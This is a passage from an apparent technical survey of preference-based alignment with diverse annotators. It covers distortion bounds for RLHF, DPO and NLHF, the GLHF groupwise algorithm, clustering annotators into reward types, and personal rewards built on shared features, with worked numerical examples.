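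Several comparisons per person would break the symmetry, because annotators who choose the special response once are likely to choose it again. The lower bound then covers only methods that rarely give a response that loses to every other one, a class that includes RLHF and NLHF.

### RLHF and DPO without a KL limit

When the developer draws both responses in a pair independently from one distribution, RLHF without a KL limit always gives the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion is then at most D² by applying the linear bound twice. First, the winner's Borda count is at least ½, so the average utility of the sampled responses is at most D times that of the winner. Second, comparing the winner's Borda count with that of the best response adds another factor of D.

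They also construct populations where RLHF does worse than NLHF's guarantee. For several values of β, the table gives both bounds and how often an annotator chooses a perfect response over a worthless one.

| β | Perfect over worthless | NLHF | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
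| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

The two methods are almost equally good when annotators are noisy, but when annotators are consistent, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, twice that of NLHF. A population with approximately these utilities gives the lower bound for β = 5.

| Share of annotators | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.6% | 0 | 0 | just over 0.01 |
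| Average | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

Response c beats b by a tiny margin. If nearly all sampled responses are b, that margin gives c the highest Borda count. Response a ties with b and narrowly beats c, but the data contain very few comparisons of a with c. RLHF therefore picks c, although a has 3.5 times c's average utility. The population is unusual, since nearly 96% of its members get almost no utility from any of the three responses.

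Gölz and colleagues confirm that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and RLHF with the same KL penalty have the same solution for mixed populations too, so every bound for RLHF also applies to DPO.

### When the data differ from the reference policy

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse, because it may restrict the policy to responses that the pooled reward ranks badly. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially in β. Their construction at β = 10 is as follows:

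| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 0.045% of annotators | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.100 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |
| Chance of beating c | 0.035% | 0.050% | |

Response c is by far the best, but suppose the reference policy almost never gives it and splits the rest of its probability evenly between a and b. With a KL limit of 1, the policy can switch entirely to a or to b, since either switch gives a KL divergence of only 0.69, but it can move very little probability to c.

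Nearly all comparisons in the data involve c. Because of the tiny minority, b does slightly better against c than a does, so b gets the higher pooled reward. RLHF moves its probability to b, whose average utility is 1/220 of a's. Annotators who compared a with b directly would choose a 73% of the time, but the data contain too few such comparisons to affect the fit.

The example depends on extreme conditions. Response c has to make up about 99.94% of the sampled responses, while the reference policy gives it a probability of practically zero. If that probability were even 10⁻²⁰, RLHF could move 1.7% of its probability to c, and the ratio would fall from 220 to 3.6, below NLHF's guarantee of 5.0.

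RLHF can also fail without a binding KL limit if the developer chooses which responses to pair. In another construction by Gölz and colleagues, annotators belong to three equally common types, responses form a chain, and nearly all comparisons are between neighbours. At each step, the type that most liked the previous response gets no utility from the new one, and the other two types each gain a little less than half of what the first type lost. At β = 5, the first step lowers the average utility from 0.333 to 0.325, but annotators choose the new response 50.9% of the time. The pooled reward therefore rises along the chain while the average utility falls towards zero, so the distortion has no upper limit. NLHF's guarantee still holds for such data.

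*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of the compared responses and the reference policy. The paper analyses RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards before policy training. If the developer samples the responses from the reference policy, the distortion is of order β, which is optimal up to a constant factor. Otherwise, in a representative range of KL penalties, it is of order β·B up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Developers who plan to use RLHF therefore have a good reason to collect comparisons of responses drawn independently from the reference policy rather than reuse comparisons of another model's responses.

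### Serving known groups differently

These guarantees all concern the population's average utility under a single policy, so a subgroup can still have a large utility gap. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that takes group memberships as input. Their algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), needs only one comparison per annotator.

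The developer names J groups in advance and knows who belongs to which. If the groups do not overlap, running NLHF separately on each is enough. Overlapping groups are harder. If women and people over 45 are two of the groups, for example, a woman over 45 belongs to both but can receive only one distribution of responses. Training a policy for every combination of memberships could require 2^J policies, most of them trained on very little data.

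For each group, GLHF keeps a response distribution, called a specialist, and a weight. All specialists start at the reference policy with equal weights. The algorithm then processes one annotator at a time.

1. It forms the current policy π for this annotator by averaging the specialists of their groups. Specialists with larger weights and larger step sizes count for more.
2. It selects a pair of responses. Passive sampling picks all pairs with equal probability. Active sampling draws the first response from π and the second uniformly from the rest.
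3. It scores the answer. Under passive sampling, if a beats b, then a scores π(b), b scores −π(a), and all other responses score zero. Under active sampling, it divides both scores by π(a) + π(b).
4. It updates the specialist of every group the annotator belongs to. Each response's probability grows or shrinks exponentially with its score, and if the result violates the KL limit, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest permitted distribution.
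5. It raises the weight of each of these specialists if the specialist's average score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative.

The step sizes shrink as scores accumulate, and each reduction pulls the specialist and its weight slightly back towards their starting values. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds. To answer a new user, the developer can pick a past round at random and use its policy for that user's memberships.

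The scores estimate how well each response does against the current policy. The current policy's average score is always zero, because π(a)·π(b) − π(b)·π(a) = 0. One specialist can therefore gain weight only if others lose it, apart from a small correction for the changing step sizes. A specialist that kept outscoring the current policy would soon make up most of it, so no specialist can keep outscoring it for long. The updates in step 4 ensure that no fixed distribution outscores a group's specialist by much. Together, these two facts limit how far any fixed distribution can beat the final policy within a group.

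### How much data GLHF needs

Let p_g be group g's share of the population. Define the comparison error E_g as the largest average margin, wins minus losses, by which any fixed permitted distribution beats the learned policy among members of g. Theorem 4 of Brodkey and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group satisfies

E_g ≤ 8√(RH/(N·p_g)) + 8RH/(N·p_g).

R is m−1 for active sampling and m(m−1)/2 for passive sampling. H = ρ + log(2J/δ) + max{1, log[J(1 + ½ log(N+1))]}, where ρ is the KL limit. The theorem does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

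With that model, the linear bound turns the comparison error into a bound on utility. Write V_g(π) for the average utility of a policy in group g, and V_g⋆ for the best that any fixed permitted distribution achieves there. Repeating the proof for NLHF within the group gives

V_g(π) ≥ V_g⋆/D − 2E_g/β.

With enough data, each group's distortion is therefore at most D, the same factor that NLHF guarantees for the whole population.

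A useful guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose there are 4 responses, 10 groups, a uniform reference policy with no binding KL limit, and δ = 0.05. For a group that makes up 10% of the population, 100,000 comparisons guarantee an error of at most 0.50 with active sampling or 0.72 with passive sampling. At β = 1, even the smaller error subtracts 1.00 from the utility bound, whose first term is at most 0.92, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Reducing the error to 0.05 with active sampling requires about 9.2 million comparisons, and the bound is then 0.92·V_g⋆ − 0.10.

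Adding groups raises the error much less than making them smaller does. With 1,000 overlapping groups instead of 10, the error for a group that makes up 10% of the population rises from 0.50 to 0.68 after 100,000 actively sampled comparisons. With 10 groups, a 1% group needs ten times as many comparisons as a 10% group to reach the same error, ignoring logarithmic terms.

Guarantees for overlapping groups do not automatically extend to the population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user who all want the same response. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. A policy that gives that response only to the second kind has a distortion of 2 in both groups and 3 overall. Including the whole population as one of the groups solves this problem.

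### Groups that agree

Group memberships help only if they are related to preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove this by reusing the population in which every comparison is a coin toss, with memberships independent of utilities. A policy that varies with such memberships has the same average utility in each group as some fixed distribution, so the factor D remains the best possible guarantee. Choosing pairs adaptively or collecting more comparisons does not improve it.

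The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members want similar things. Let S_g be the average utility that members of g would get if each received their own favourite response, minus V_g⋆. Then

V_g(π) ≥ V_g⋆ − E_g/(2σ(β) − 1) − (D − 1)·S_g.

The proof applies the linear bound to how far each response's utility falls below that of the member's favourite, rather than to the utility itself. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows a policy that always gives it, S_g is zero and the distortion approaches 1 as data accumulate.

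Approximate agreement is enough for a good result. If β = 5, V_g⋆ = 0.8 and S_g = 0.05, the stronger bound guarantees an average utility of 0.72 with unlimited data, while the general bound guarantees 0.32. Dividing the population more finely may reduce S_g but leaves fewer comparisons per group.

### Tests of GLHF

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups and used the remaining 3,369 for the experiment. The groups were all respondents, those aged 45 and over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as utilities. Each respondent in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers measured the results on the other respondents' ratings.

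In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Two of the answers were wrong.

The table gives the mean distortion of the worst-off group. At β = ∞ the higher-rated response always wins. "GLHF without groups" is GLHF with everyone in a single group, and the uniform policy gives each response equally often. All policies stayed within a KL divergence of 0.5 of the uniform policy.

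| Study | β | GLHF | NLHF | GLHF without groups | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | ∞ | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Coffee | 4 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Synthetic | ∞ | 1.07 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.74 |
| Synthetic | 4 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the two methods that treat everyone the same were worse for the worst-off group than no training. They raised the population's average utility but lowered utility for several subgroups. Relaxing the KL limit on the trained policies made this problem worse for NLHF but improved GLHF's results. Active sampling contributed little to GLHF's advantage, since passive sampling gave 1.09 in the coffee study and 1.10 in the synthetic one at β = ∞.

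GLHF did far better here than its theorem guarantees. With about 3,000 training comparisons and δ = 0.05, Theorem 4 allows an error of up to 0.85 for the whole population. For the group aged 45 and over, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible margin, so it is uninformative. At β = ∞, D is also infinite.

The choice of groups favoured GLHF. Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included groups whose preferences differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data before setting aside a sample for choosing the groups. NLHF also had no access to the group memberships. The results therefore show that knowing relevant groups helps, but not that GLHF uses this knowledge better than other methods would.

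## Grouping annotators by their comparisons

With linked data, a developer can group annotators who answer alike and fit one reward to each group. If the developer already knows each group's reward, a few dozen comparisons are often enough to tell which group an annotator belongs to. Usually, though, the developer has to use the same comparisons to learn the rewards and to group the annotators, so mistakes in one task carry over to the other.

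### Placing a person among known types

Suppose that the developer knows the rewards of two equally common types and wants to place a new annotator. The best rule is to calculate how probable the person's answers are under each reward and pick the type with the higher probability. If the types choose the first response in a pair with probabilities p and q, their overlap on that pair is

S = √(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)).

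This formula is the same one used earlier for the overlap between two types' best policies, now applied to their choice rates. After n independent answers to such pairs, the chance of assigning the person to the wrong type is at most S^n/2. This bound holds because the exact error is half the sum, over all possible sequences of answers, of the smaller of the two types' probabilities. The smaller of two probabilities is at most the square root of their product, and these square roots add up to S^n.

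If one type chooses the first response 73% of the time and the other 27%, S is 0.888. The error is therefore at most 4.6% after 20 comparisons and 0.4% after 40, and the exact errors are 1.6% and 0.1%. After three comparisons, which is more than the average user contributed to the LM Arena data, the error is 18%.

| Choice rates of the two types | Comparisons that guarantee an error below 5% |
|---|---|
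| 55% and 45% | 459 |
| 60% and 40% | 113 |
| 73% and 27% | 20 |
| 88% and 12% | 6 |
| 95% and 5% | 3 |

Only comparisons on which the types differ count towards these numbers. If the 73% and 27% types differ on only one prompt in five, the developer needs about 100 comparisons per person instead of 20.

### Learning the types at the same time

When the rewards are unknown, the standard approach is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between sorting people into groups and fitting each group's reward. Chakraborty and colleagues use EM with hard assignment, so each person belongs to exactly one group at a time.

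1. Choose K and start with K reward models.
2. For each person and each reward r_u, multiply together σ(r_u(x,winner) − r_u(x,loser)) over all of the person's comparisons. Assign the person to the reward with the largest product.
3. Refit each reward by maximum likelihood to the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing or another stopping rule applies.

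If step 3 finds the best fit, neither step can lower the total likelihood. There are only finitely many ways to divide N people into K groups, so the procedure eventually stops improving.

Standard EM gives each person a probability of belonging to each type, proportional to the type's share w_u times the product in step 2. It uses these probabilities as weights when it refits the rewards, and it re-estimates the shares. Hard assignment ignores the shares and the uncertainty about each person, which exaggerates the differences between groups. In the earlier example of the 73% and 27% types, if hard assignment starts from the true rewards and has one comparison per person, it separates those who chose the first response from those who chose the second, so the groups' choice rates become 100% and 0%. With three comparisons per person the rates settle at 80% and 20%, and with five at 76% and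 24%. Adding more people doesn't correct this error, but with 20 comparisons per person it falls to about 0.1 percentage points.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) maximises the same total likelihood, with rewards that are linear in features learned beforehand from everyone's comparisons. It then trains one policy for each group. Because the exact maximisation is difficult, the paper also proposes ClusterDPO, an algorithm that trains the policies directly. ClusterDPO picks K people at random, trains one policy on each person's comparisons and puts everyone else in a random group. In each round it picks K people again, moves each of them to the group whose policy makes their choices most probable, and updates the policies for a few steps on those people's comparisons. After the last round it reassigns everyone.

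### Bad starts and small groups

Either algorithm can get stuck in a poor grouping. Suppose K is 3, three equally common types choose a over b 95%, 85% and 10% of the time, and everyone judges 100 such pairs. If one starting reward lies between the 95% and 85% types and the other two lie near the 10% type, hard assignment puts the first two types in one group, with an estimated rate of 90%. It splits the 10% type into people who happened to choose a slightly more often than that type's average and people who chose it slightly less often. The procedure then stops because no one's answers fit another group better, even though grouping people by their true type would give a higher likelihood.

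When the algorithm starts from K random people, such failures become more likely as K grows. If the types are equally common in a large population, the chance that the K people include one of each type is 50% for K = 2, 22% for K = 3 and 4% for K = 5. If there are two types and one makes up only 5% of the population, the chance is 9.5%. The algorithm can still recover from a start that misses a type, but developers have good reason to run it many times and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

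Members of rare types are hard to identify even when the developer knows every reward. Suppose the 27% type makes up 1% of the population and everyone answers 20 comparisons. Hard assignment misplaces only 1.6% of people, but because almost everyone belongs to the common type, 61% of the people it puts in the rare group don't belong there. With 40 comparisons each, that share falls to 10%.

Standard EM with the correct shares uses a stricter threshold, giving the rare type the higher probability only when at least 13 of a person's 20 answers favour it. This rule finds 85% of the rare type's members, and only about 5% of the resulting group belong to other types. The group may still be too small to learn from, since ten people with 20 comparisons each provide only 200 comparisons for fitting their reward.

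A large reward model can memorise an annotator's choices and give them a high probability, even if the annotator has little in common with the rest of the group. If the developer uses the same comparisons to train the reward models and to assign annotators to groups, annotators may stay in the groups they started in. The developer can avoid this by basing the assignments on comparisons held out from training.

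### How the number of groups affects the error

The main guarantee for this approach is Theorem 3.4 of Park and colleagues. It bounds the gap between the average reward each person would get from their own best policy and what they get from their group's policy, with no KL term. Averaged over people, the gap is with high probability at most

(c/γ) · [log(2K/δ)/n + Ks·log(n/s)/n + s·log(A/δ)/(γ²Nn) + b² + a remainder]^(1/4).

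Here K is the number of groups the developer chooses, s is the number of shared features, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible reward gap. The quantity A measures the size of the reward class. The constant c is unspecified and absorbs the coverage coefficient.

The log(2K/δ)/n term comes from sorting annotators into groups, the Ks·log(n/s)/n term from fitting K rewards with s weights each, and the term containing A from learning the shared features. All three are forms of variance. The remainder shrinks like 1/(Nn)², up to logarithmic factors.

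The bias, b, measures how much people differ from their group. Each reward in the class has an average log-likelihood on a person's comparisons and another on the group's. For each person, the largest difference between the two is taken over all rewards in the class, and b is the average of these largest differences over everyone. If the developer merges equal numbers of people who choose the first response 73% and 27% of the time, the group's rate is 50%, so each person's rate is 23 percentage points from it. With reward gaps of at most 2, b is then 0.23 × 2 = 0.46.

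Using more groups can reduce b, because the developer merges people who differ less, but it increases the variance. Raising K from 2 to 8 multiplies the contribution of the Ks term by 1.4.

The bound falls slowly with more data because the proof takes a square root twice. Its bound on the error in log-likelihood shrinks like 1/√n. This controls the squared error of the reward, so the bound on the loss in average reward shrinks like the square root of 1/√n, which is 1/n^(1/4). Halving the variance part therefore takes about 16 times as many comparisons per person, compared with four times as many at a rate of 1/√n. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to needing a bound that holds for every possible assignment of people to groups.

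The Ks term looks improvable. For any fixed grouping, all Nn comparisons help to fit the Ks weights, so standard arguments would divide by Nn where the theorem divides by n. The part of the bound that comes from sorting people into groups would still depend on n, because adding new people gives no further information about those already in the data.

The theorem is weak as a numerical guarantee. In the merged example, 1/γ is about 9.5, so the bias alone contributes about 6.5c to the bound, although nobody can lose more than 2.

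The theorem also does not guarantee that the algorithm finds the true types. It computes b for whatever groups the algorithm produces, and it assumes that the likelihood is maximised exactly, which ClusterDPO does not guarantee. It also requires people's weights to vary in all s directions, which is possible in a population with exactly K types only if s is at most K. Park and colleagues do not use pessimism, because it would require a set of plausible rewards for every possible grouping. They instead assume that the data cover every policy well.

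### When one group is enough

Annotators who differ only slightly can be treated as a single group, which avoids the need to sort them. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how small the differences must be. In each of T rounds, N annotators compare a response from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal annotator defines the correct choice rates. Real annotators' rates may deviate from these, but each annotator's absolute deviations add up to at most ω over all rounds.

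The measure of performance is regret. In each round, the policy falls short of the best policy by some amount in its chance of beating the reference policy in the eyes of the ideal annotator, and regret adds up these amounts. When the learner doesn't also have to discover how its environment works, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

√(T/N) + ω,

ignoring logarithms and the number of features. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which its current estimates are uncertain, and this keeps the annotators' deviations from accumulating faster than ω.

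Shi and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order max{√(T/N), ω} in some case. To prove the ω part, they construct a case where one of two responses is better by ω/T in choice probability, but every annotator answers at random. Each annotator stays within the allowed deviation, yet the data contain no information about which response is better.

More annotators therefore help until ω reaches about √(T/N), which is an average deviation of 1/√(TN) per comparison. A choice rate estimated from TN answers has roughly the same sampling error, so pooling stops helping when the bias exceeds that error. With 25 annotators and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is an average deviation of only 0.2 percentage points.

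Ignoring the deviations can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard algorithm that treats all answers as unbiased has regret of order ω√T. In the example with ω = 20, this is about 2,000, compared with about 40 for the weighted algorithm, omitting constants.

The result suits annotators who nearly agree, or who share a standard and occasionally misapply it. If two persistent types of annotator choose a response 73% and 27% of the time, at least one type deviates from any common rate by 23 percentage points or more in every such round, so ω grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes vacuous. Shi and colleagues leave populations with several legitimate objectives to future work.

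### Clustering by net wins

*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives a way to group people without first fitting rewards. It studies a mixture of Bradley–Terry types in which everyone judges a few pairs from the same set of m items. Each person's record has one entry for each of the m(m−1)/2 possible pairs, but most entries are empty, so two people of the same type may not have judged any of the same pairs.

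The proposed method reduces each annotator's record to a net-win vector, whose m entries are each item's wins minus its losses. This loses little information about the annotator's type, because the average records lie close to a space of only m−1 dimensions, and taking net wins amounts to projecting onto that space. Spectral clustering, a standard method that groups points using the main directions in which they vary, then approximately recovers the types if their net-win vectors are far enough apart.

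The algorithm estimates the rewards of most people accurately from a number of comparisons per type of order

K · max{m, N} · log m · log²N.

If the types are equally large and there are at least as many people as items, this comes to K²·log m·log²N comparisons per person, up to a constant. The requirement grows slowly with the population but quadratically with the number of types.

RLHF annotators rarely judge a common set of responses. For each annotator, a developer could instead add up the feature differences between the winning and losing responses. This sum is the same as the net-win vector when every item has its own feature. The guarantee doesn't cover this version, but starting EM from these sums could work better than starting it from K random annotators.

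### Tests of recovery

Chakraborty and colleagues tested hard assignment on the three pairs of opposed groups from their Tulu2-7B experiments. Each training set contained 60 users simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each group, and K was 2. After the fourth iteration, the procedure had assigned every user to the correct group. This was an easy case because the groups were equal in size, K was correct and all members of a group had the same preference prompt. The experiments with unequal group ratios tested only the pooled reward, so they don't show whether the procedure can find a minority.

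Results for real people are much less clear. Park and colleagues used the Reddit TL;DR dataset, in which paid workers compared summaries of posts. They took 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five most active workers and divided the workers into two groups. With LLaMA3 8B, the group rewards predicted choices better than a pooled reward by a statistically significant margin. But five people are too few to reveal the types in a population, and few annotators make thousands of comparisons.

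In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used 21 workers from the same dataset. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B together with an embedding (a short vector) for each worker, then formed two groups of workers with similar embeddings. The pooled reward correctly predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, and the two group rewards correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

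All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper gives no error bars, and two separate test sets would each need about 20,000 comparisons for a difference of one percentage point to reach two standard errors. The paper also doesn't report the pooled reward's accuracy for each group, so one group's choices may have been easier to predict.

The groups may not be stable. With embeddings of length 8, Shashidhar and colleagues list workers 8 and 9 as highly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. With length 16, they list workers 3 and 5 (0.45) and workers 5 and 15 (0.41), and none of the pairs they list for length 8 appears. Even 0.80 is weak evidence of similarity, since about one of the 210 pairs among 21 random vectors of length 8 would exceed it.

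### Choosing the number of groups

The algorithms in all three studies require the developer to set K, the number of groups. Shashidhar and colleagues describe theirs as finding the optimal number of groups, but its formulas take K as given. The developer cannot choose K from the likelihood on the training data alone, because allowing another group never makes the best fit worse.

Suppose every annotator is indifferent between two styles of answer and judges 20 pairs. With K = 2, hard assignment separates people who happened to choose the first style more often from those who chose it less often. The groups have choice rates of 59% and 41%, and the average loss per comparison (−log σ) falls from 0.693 to 0.678. On new comparisons from the same people, both groups choose each style half the time, and the loss rises to 0.709, which is worse than the 0.693 from a single reward.

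The developer should therefore set aside some comparisons from every person, form the groups using the rest, and measure how well each group's reward predicts the choices left out. The baseline is how well the pooled reward predicts those same choices. A sensible K is the smallest number of groups beyond which the predictions stop improving. Checking this separately for each group keeps a good fit for a large group from hiding a poor fit for a small one.

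The developer can also split each person's comparisons in half and check whether both halves place the person in the same group. If the 73% and 27% types really exist and each half contains 20 comparisons, the two assignments match 97% of the time. For the two groups of indifferent people, they would match about 50% of the time. Another check is to compare runs from different starting points, although a stable result isn't necessarily useful.

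Groups can be stable and predict new choices well even when they prefer the same responses. If all annotators have the same favourite, but half choose it 73% of the time and the other half choose it 95% of the time, two rewards fit better than one. The second reward is roughly three times the first, so the groups rank the responses identically but differ in consistency, or perhaps in strength of preference.

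The earlier limit for a single policy, −λ log S, is worth checking before training separate policies, with S computed from two groups' best policies. If this limit is small on typical prompts, separating the groups gains little.

If predictions keep improving as the number of groups K grows, while people keep changing groups, the population probably doesn't consist of a few types. People may instead vary continuously. If so, giving each person their own weights on shared features would describe them better than adding more groups.

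## Personal rewards built on a shared representation

Fitting a separate reward with d weights to each person takes far more comparisons than most people provide. The usual remedy is to assume that everyone judges responses by the same s features, with s much smaller than d, and that people differ only in the weight they give each feature. The developer then learns the features from everyone's comparisons and each person's weights from their own comparisons.

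### The model and its parameters

Annotator i has the reward

r_i(x,a) = h_i · ψ(x,a), with ψ(x,a) = Mᵀφ(x,a).

The d × s matrix M, which is the same for every annotator, turns the original d features into s shared ones. The vector h_i contains annotator i's personal weights on those s features. One shared feature might measure how technical a response is and another how long it is. Learned features need not have a clear meaning, because rotating M and all the personal weights together leaves every reward unchanged.

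A population of K types fits this model with s no larger than K, because K weight vectors span at most K dimensions. But the model also allows every annotator to have a different reward.

Fitting N people separately means estimating Nd weights, while the shared model has about ds + Ns. With 1,000 people, 1,000 features and s = 3, that is 6,000 unknowns instead of a million. Dividing the unknowns by the Nn comparisons gives a rough idea of the average squared error in the rewards. It is d/n for people fitted alone, and for the shared model it is

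s/n + ds/(Nn).

The personal part, s/n, shrinks only if each person answers more comparisons. The common part, ds/(Nn), also shrinks when more people join.

### Guarantees for every annotator

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound of this two-part form for linear rewards. They fit M and all the personal weights jointly by maximum likelihood, and they measure the squared error of the fitted reward differences on each annotator's own pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error is for every annotator at most of order

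s²/n + (d·s²·log d + s·log(N/δ)) / (Nn).

Park and colleagues allow the shared features to be a nonlinear function of the original ones, and they bound the loss of the resulting policies. After the joint fit, they use pessimism to choose each person's policy, considering only rewards that nearly agree with the fitted ones on each person's comparisons. Their Theorem 3.1 bounds every annotator's loss in average reward, with no KL term, by a constant times

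C · √( s·log(A/δ)/(γ⁴Nn) + (s + log(N/δ))/(γ²n) ).

As before, C is a coverage coefficient, γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap, and A measures the size of the reward class. The formula omits a regularisation term that the developer can make as small as desired. For linear features, log A is of order ds + Ns up to logarithms. Ignoring γ and logarithms, the expression under the root is then s²/n + ds²/(Nn), which agrees with Zhong and colleagues.

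### The remaining factor of √s

Theorem 3.3 of Park and colleagues shows that, for s above 6 and enough comparisons, no method can guarantee every annotator a loss below a constant times C·√(s/n). Even a developer who knew the shared features exactly would face an ordinary single-reward problem with s features for each person, and other people's answers would give no information about that person's weights.

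With very many annotators, the upper bound approaches C·s/√n, which is √s times the lower bound. Closing this gap would reduce the number of comparisons needed per person by a factor of s.

The extra factor of s comes from guaranteeing a result for every individual. Averaged over annotators, the joint fit's squared error is of order (ds + Ns)/(Nn), without the extra s. To bound one person's error, the proof first has to bound the error in the shared features. People's weights have limited length, so a typical feature receives only about 1/s of the total squared weight, and the squared error in that feature could be s times the average error. The proof therefore multiplies the whole average by s, including the part from estimating personal weights.

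Park and colleagues leave this factor to future work. They suggest that the bound is already nearly optimal for some classes of features, because log A can be small. But the reward class always includes N free weight vectors of length s, so log A is normally at least of order Ns and the gap remains.

### A numerical comparison

Suppose d = 1,000, s = 3, N = 1,000 and n = 5,000. The table drops all constants, including those that depend on γ.

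| | Squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Each person alone, d/n | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Bound of Zhong and colleagues | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| Parameter count, s/n + ds/(Nn) | 0.0012 | 0.035 |
| Order of the lower bound, s/n | 0.0006 | 0.024 |

The lower bound is only a rough guide here because the theorem requires s > 6. Fitting one annotator's reward separately would take about 70,000 comparisons to reach a squared error of 0.014.

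Most of that 0.014 comes from the common part, so recruiting more annotators would lower the bound. With 10,000 annotators it falls to 0.003, but adding more can never bring it below s²/n = 0.0018. With fewer than about 60 annotators, the bound is worse than the one for fitting each annotator separately.

These figures are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting an actual loss. For example, if reward gaps can reach 2, 1/γ is 9.5, and this factor alone multiplies the personal part of the loss in Theorem 3.1.

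### How many comparisons each person must provide

Zhong and colleagues conclude that on the order of s² comparisons are enough to learn an individual's reward. Their theorem doesn't support this, because it also requires n, the number of comparisons from each annotator, to be well above d + log(N/δ). If n is below d, a person's comparisons cannot cover all d feature directions. The example meets this condition, since its 5,000 comparisons per annotator are five times d, but that many comparisons are already enough to fit a person's reward alone with moderate accuracy. The theorem shows that sharing a representation improves the estimate for annotators who already have many comparisons.

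Park and colleagues make a similar assumption (Assumption 4). For every pair of candidate feature maps, the sample covariance of the features must be within about 10% of its true value. This holds only above a certain sample size, which for linear features is of order d up to logarithms. Their algorithm checks each person's fit on that person's own comparisons, so it appears that n itself must reach this size, not just the total Nn.

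Few annotators provide this much data, since reward models can use thousands of features and many people make only a few comparisons. The parameter count doesn't require n to exceed d, so the condition may be a limitation of the proofs. But for now, neither theorem covers many annotators with a few dozen comparisons each.

In their survey, Liu and colleagues also treat it as an open question when personal rewards can be identified from sparse comparisons. They connect the problem to hierarchical statistical models, which typically pull the estimates for people with little data towards the population average.

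### Adapting to a new annotator

The case for needing few comparisons is stronger for someone who arrives after the features have been learned. The developer keeps ψ fixed and fits only the newcomer's s weights, by maximum likelihood. Theorem 3.2 of Park and colleagues bounds the newcomer's loss by a constant times

C · √( s·log(A/δ)/(γ⁴Nn) + (s + log(1/δ))/(γ²n₀) ),

where n₀ is the newcomer's number of comparisons. (Park and colleagues state the theorem for n₀ = n and note that their results extend to unequal numbers.)

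In the numerical example, a newcomer with 50 comparisons has a squared error of about 0.064, again dropping constants and logarithms. Learning all 1,000 weights to the same accuracy from the newcomer's answers alone would take about 15,700 comparisons. The condition on sample size is also milder. Because the newcomer's answers played no part in choosing the features, they only have to cover s directions, which standard results show requires on the order of s comparisons.

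The guarantee fails if the newcomer cares about something the shared features leave out. More comparisons from that person don't help while the features stay fixed. Updating the features for each user avoids this restriction but risks overfitting. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) compromises between these approaches by using many users' data to find a starting point from which a reward model can adapt to one person in a few training steps.

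### Adaptation without retraining

A transformer can also infer a newcomer's preferences from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* analyses a transformer with one layer of linear attention. For each of the newcomer's comparisons, the model subtracts the losing response's features from the winning response's features. It averages these differences and multiplies the average by a fixed matrix, learned from earlier people, to estimate the newcomer's weights.

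The paper proves that this estimate can remain wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose there is only one feature, and the two responses in each pair differ by 1 in it. The average is 0.46 for someone with weight 1 and 0.995 for someone with weight 6. Multiplying by 2.16 recovers the first person's weight but gives the second person a weight of 2.15 instead of 6. The model then predicts that the second person will choose the better response 90% of the time, when the true rate is 99.75%.

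The theorem covers only a model that decodes the average linearly, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that adapting to unseen people from binary choices is "fundamentally impossible", even with more expressive transformers. In the example, the log-odds of the second person's choice rate are exactly 6. With more features, the average difference still determines the weights uniquely if the comparisons vary every feature, and maximum likelihood recovers them.

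The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making, evidence accumulates noisily at a rate equal to the reward difference until it reaches one of two thresholds. Count a choice of a as +1 and a choice of b as −1. With suitably scaled thresholds, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and

reward difference = ½ · (average choice)/(average response time).

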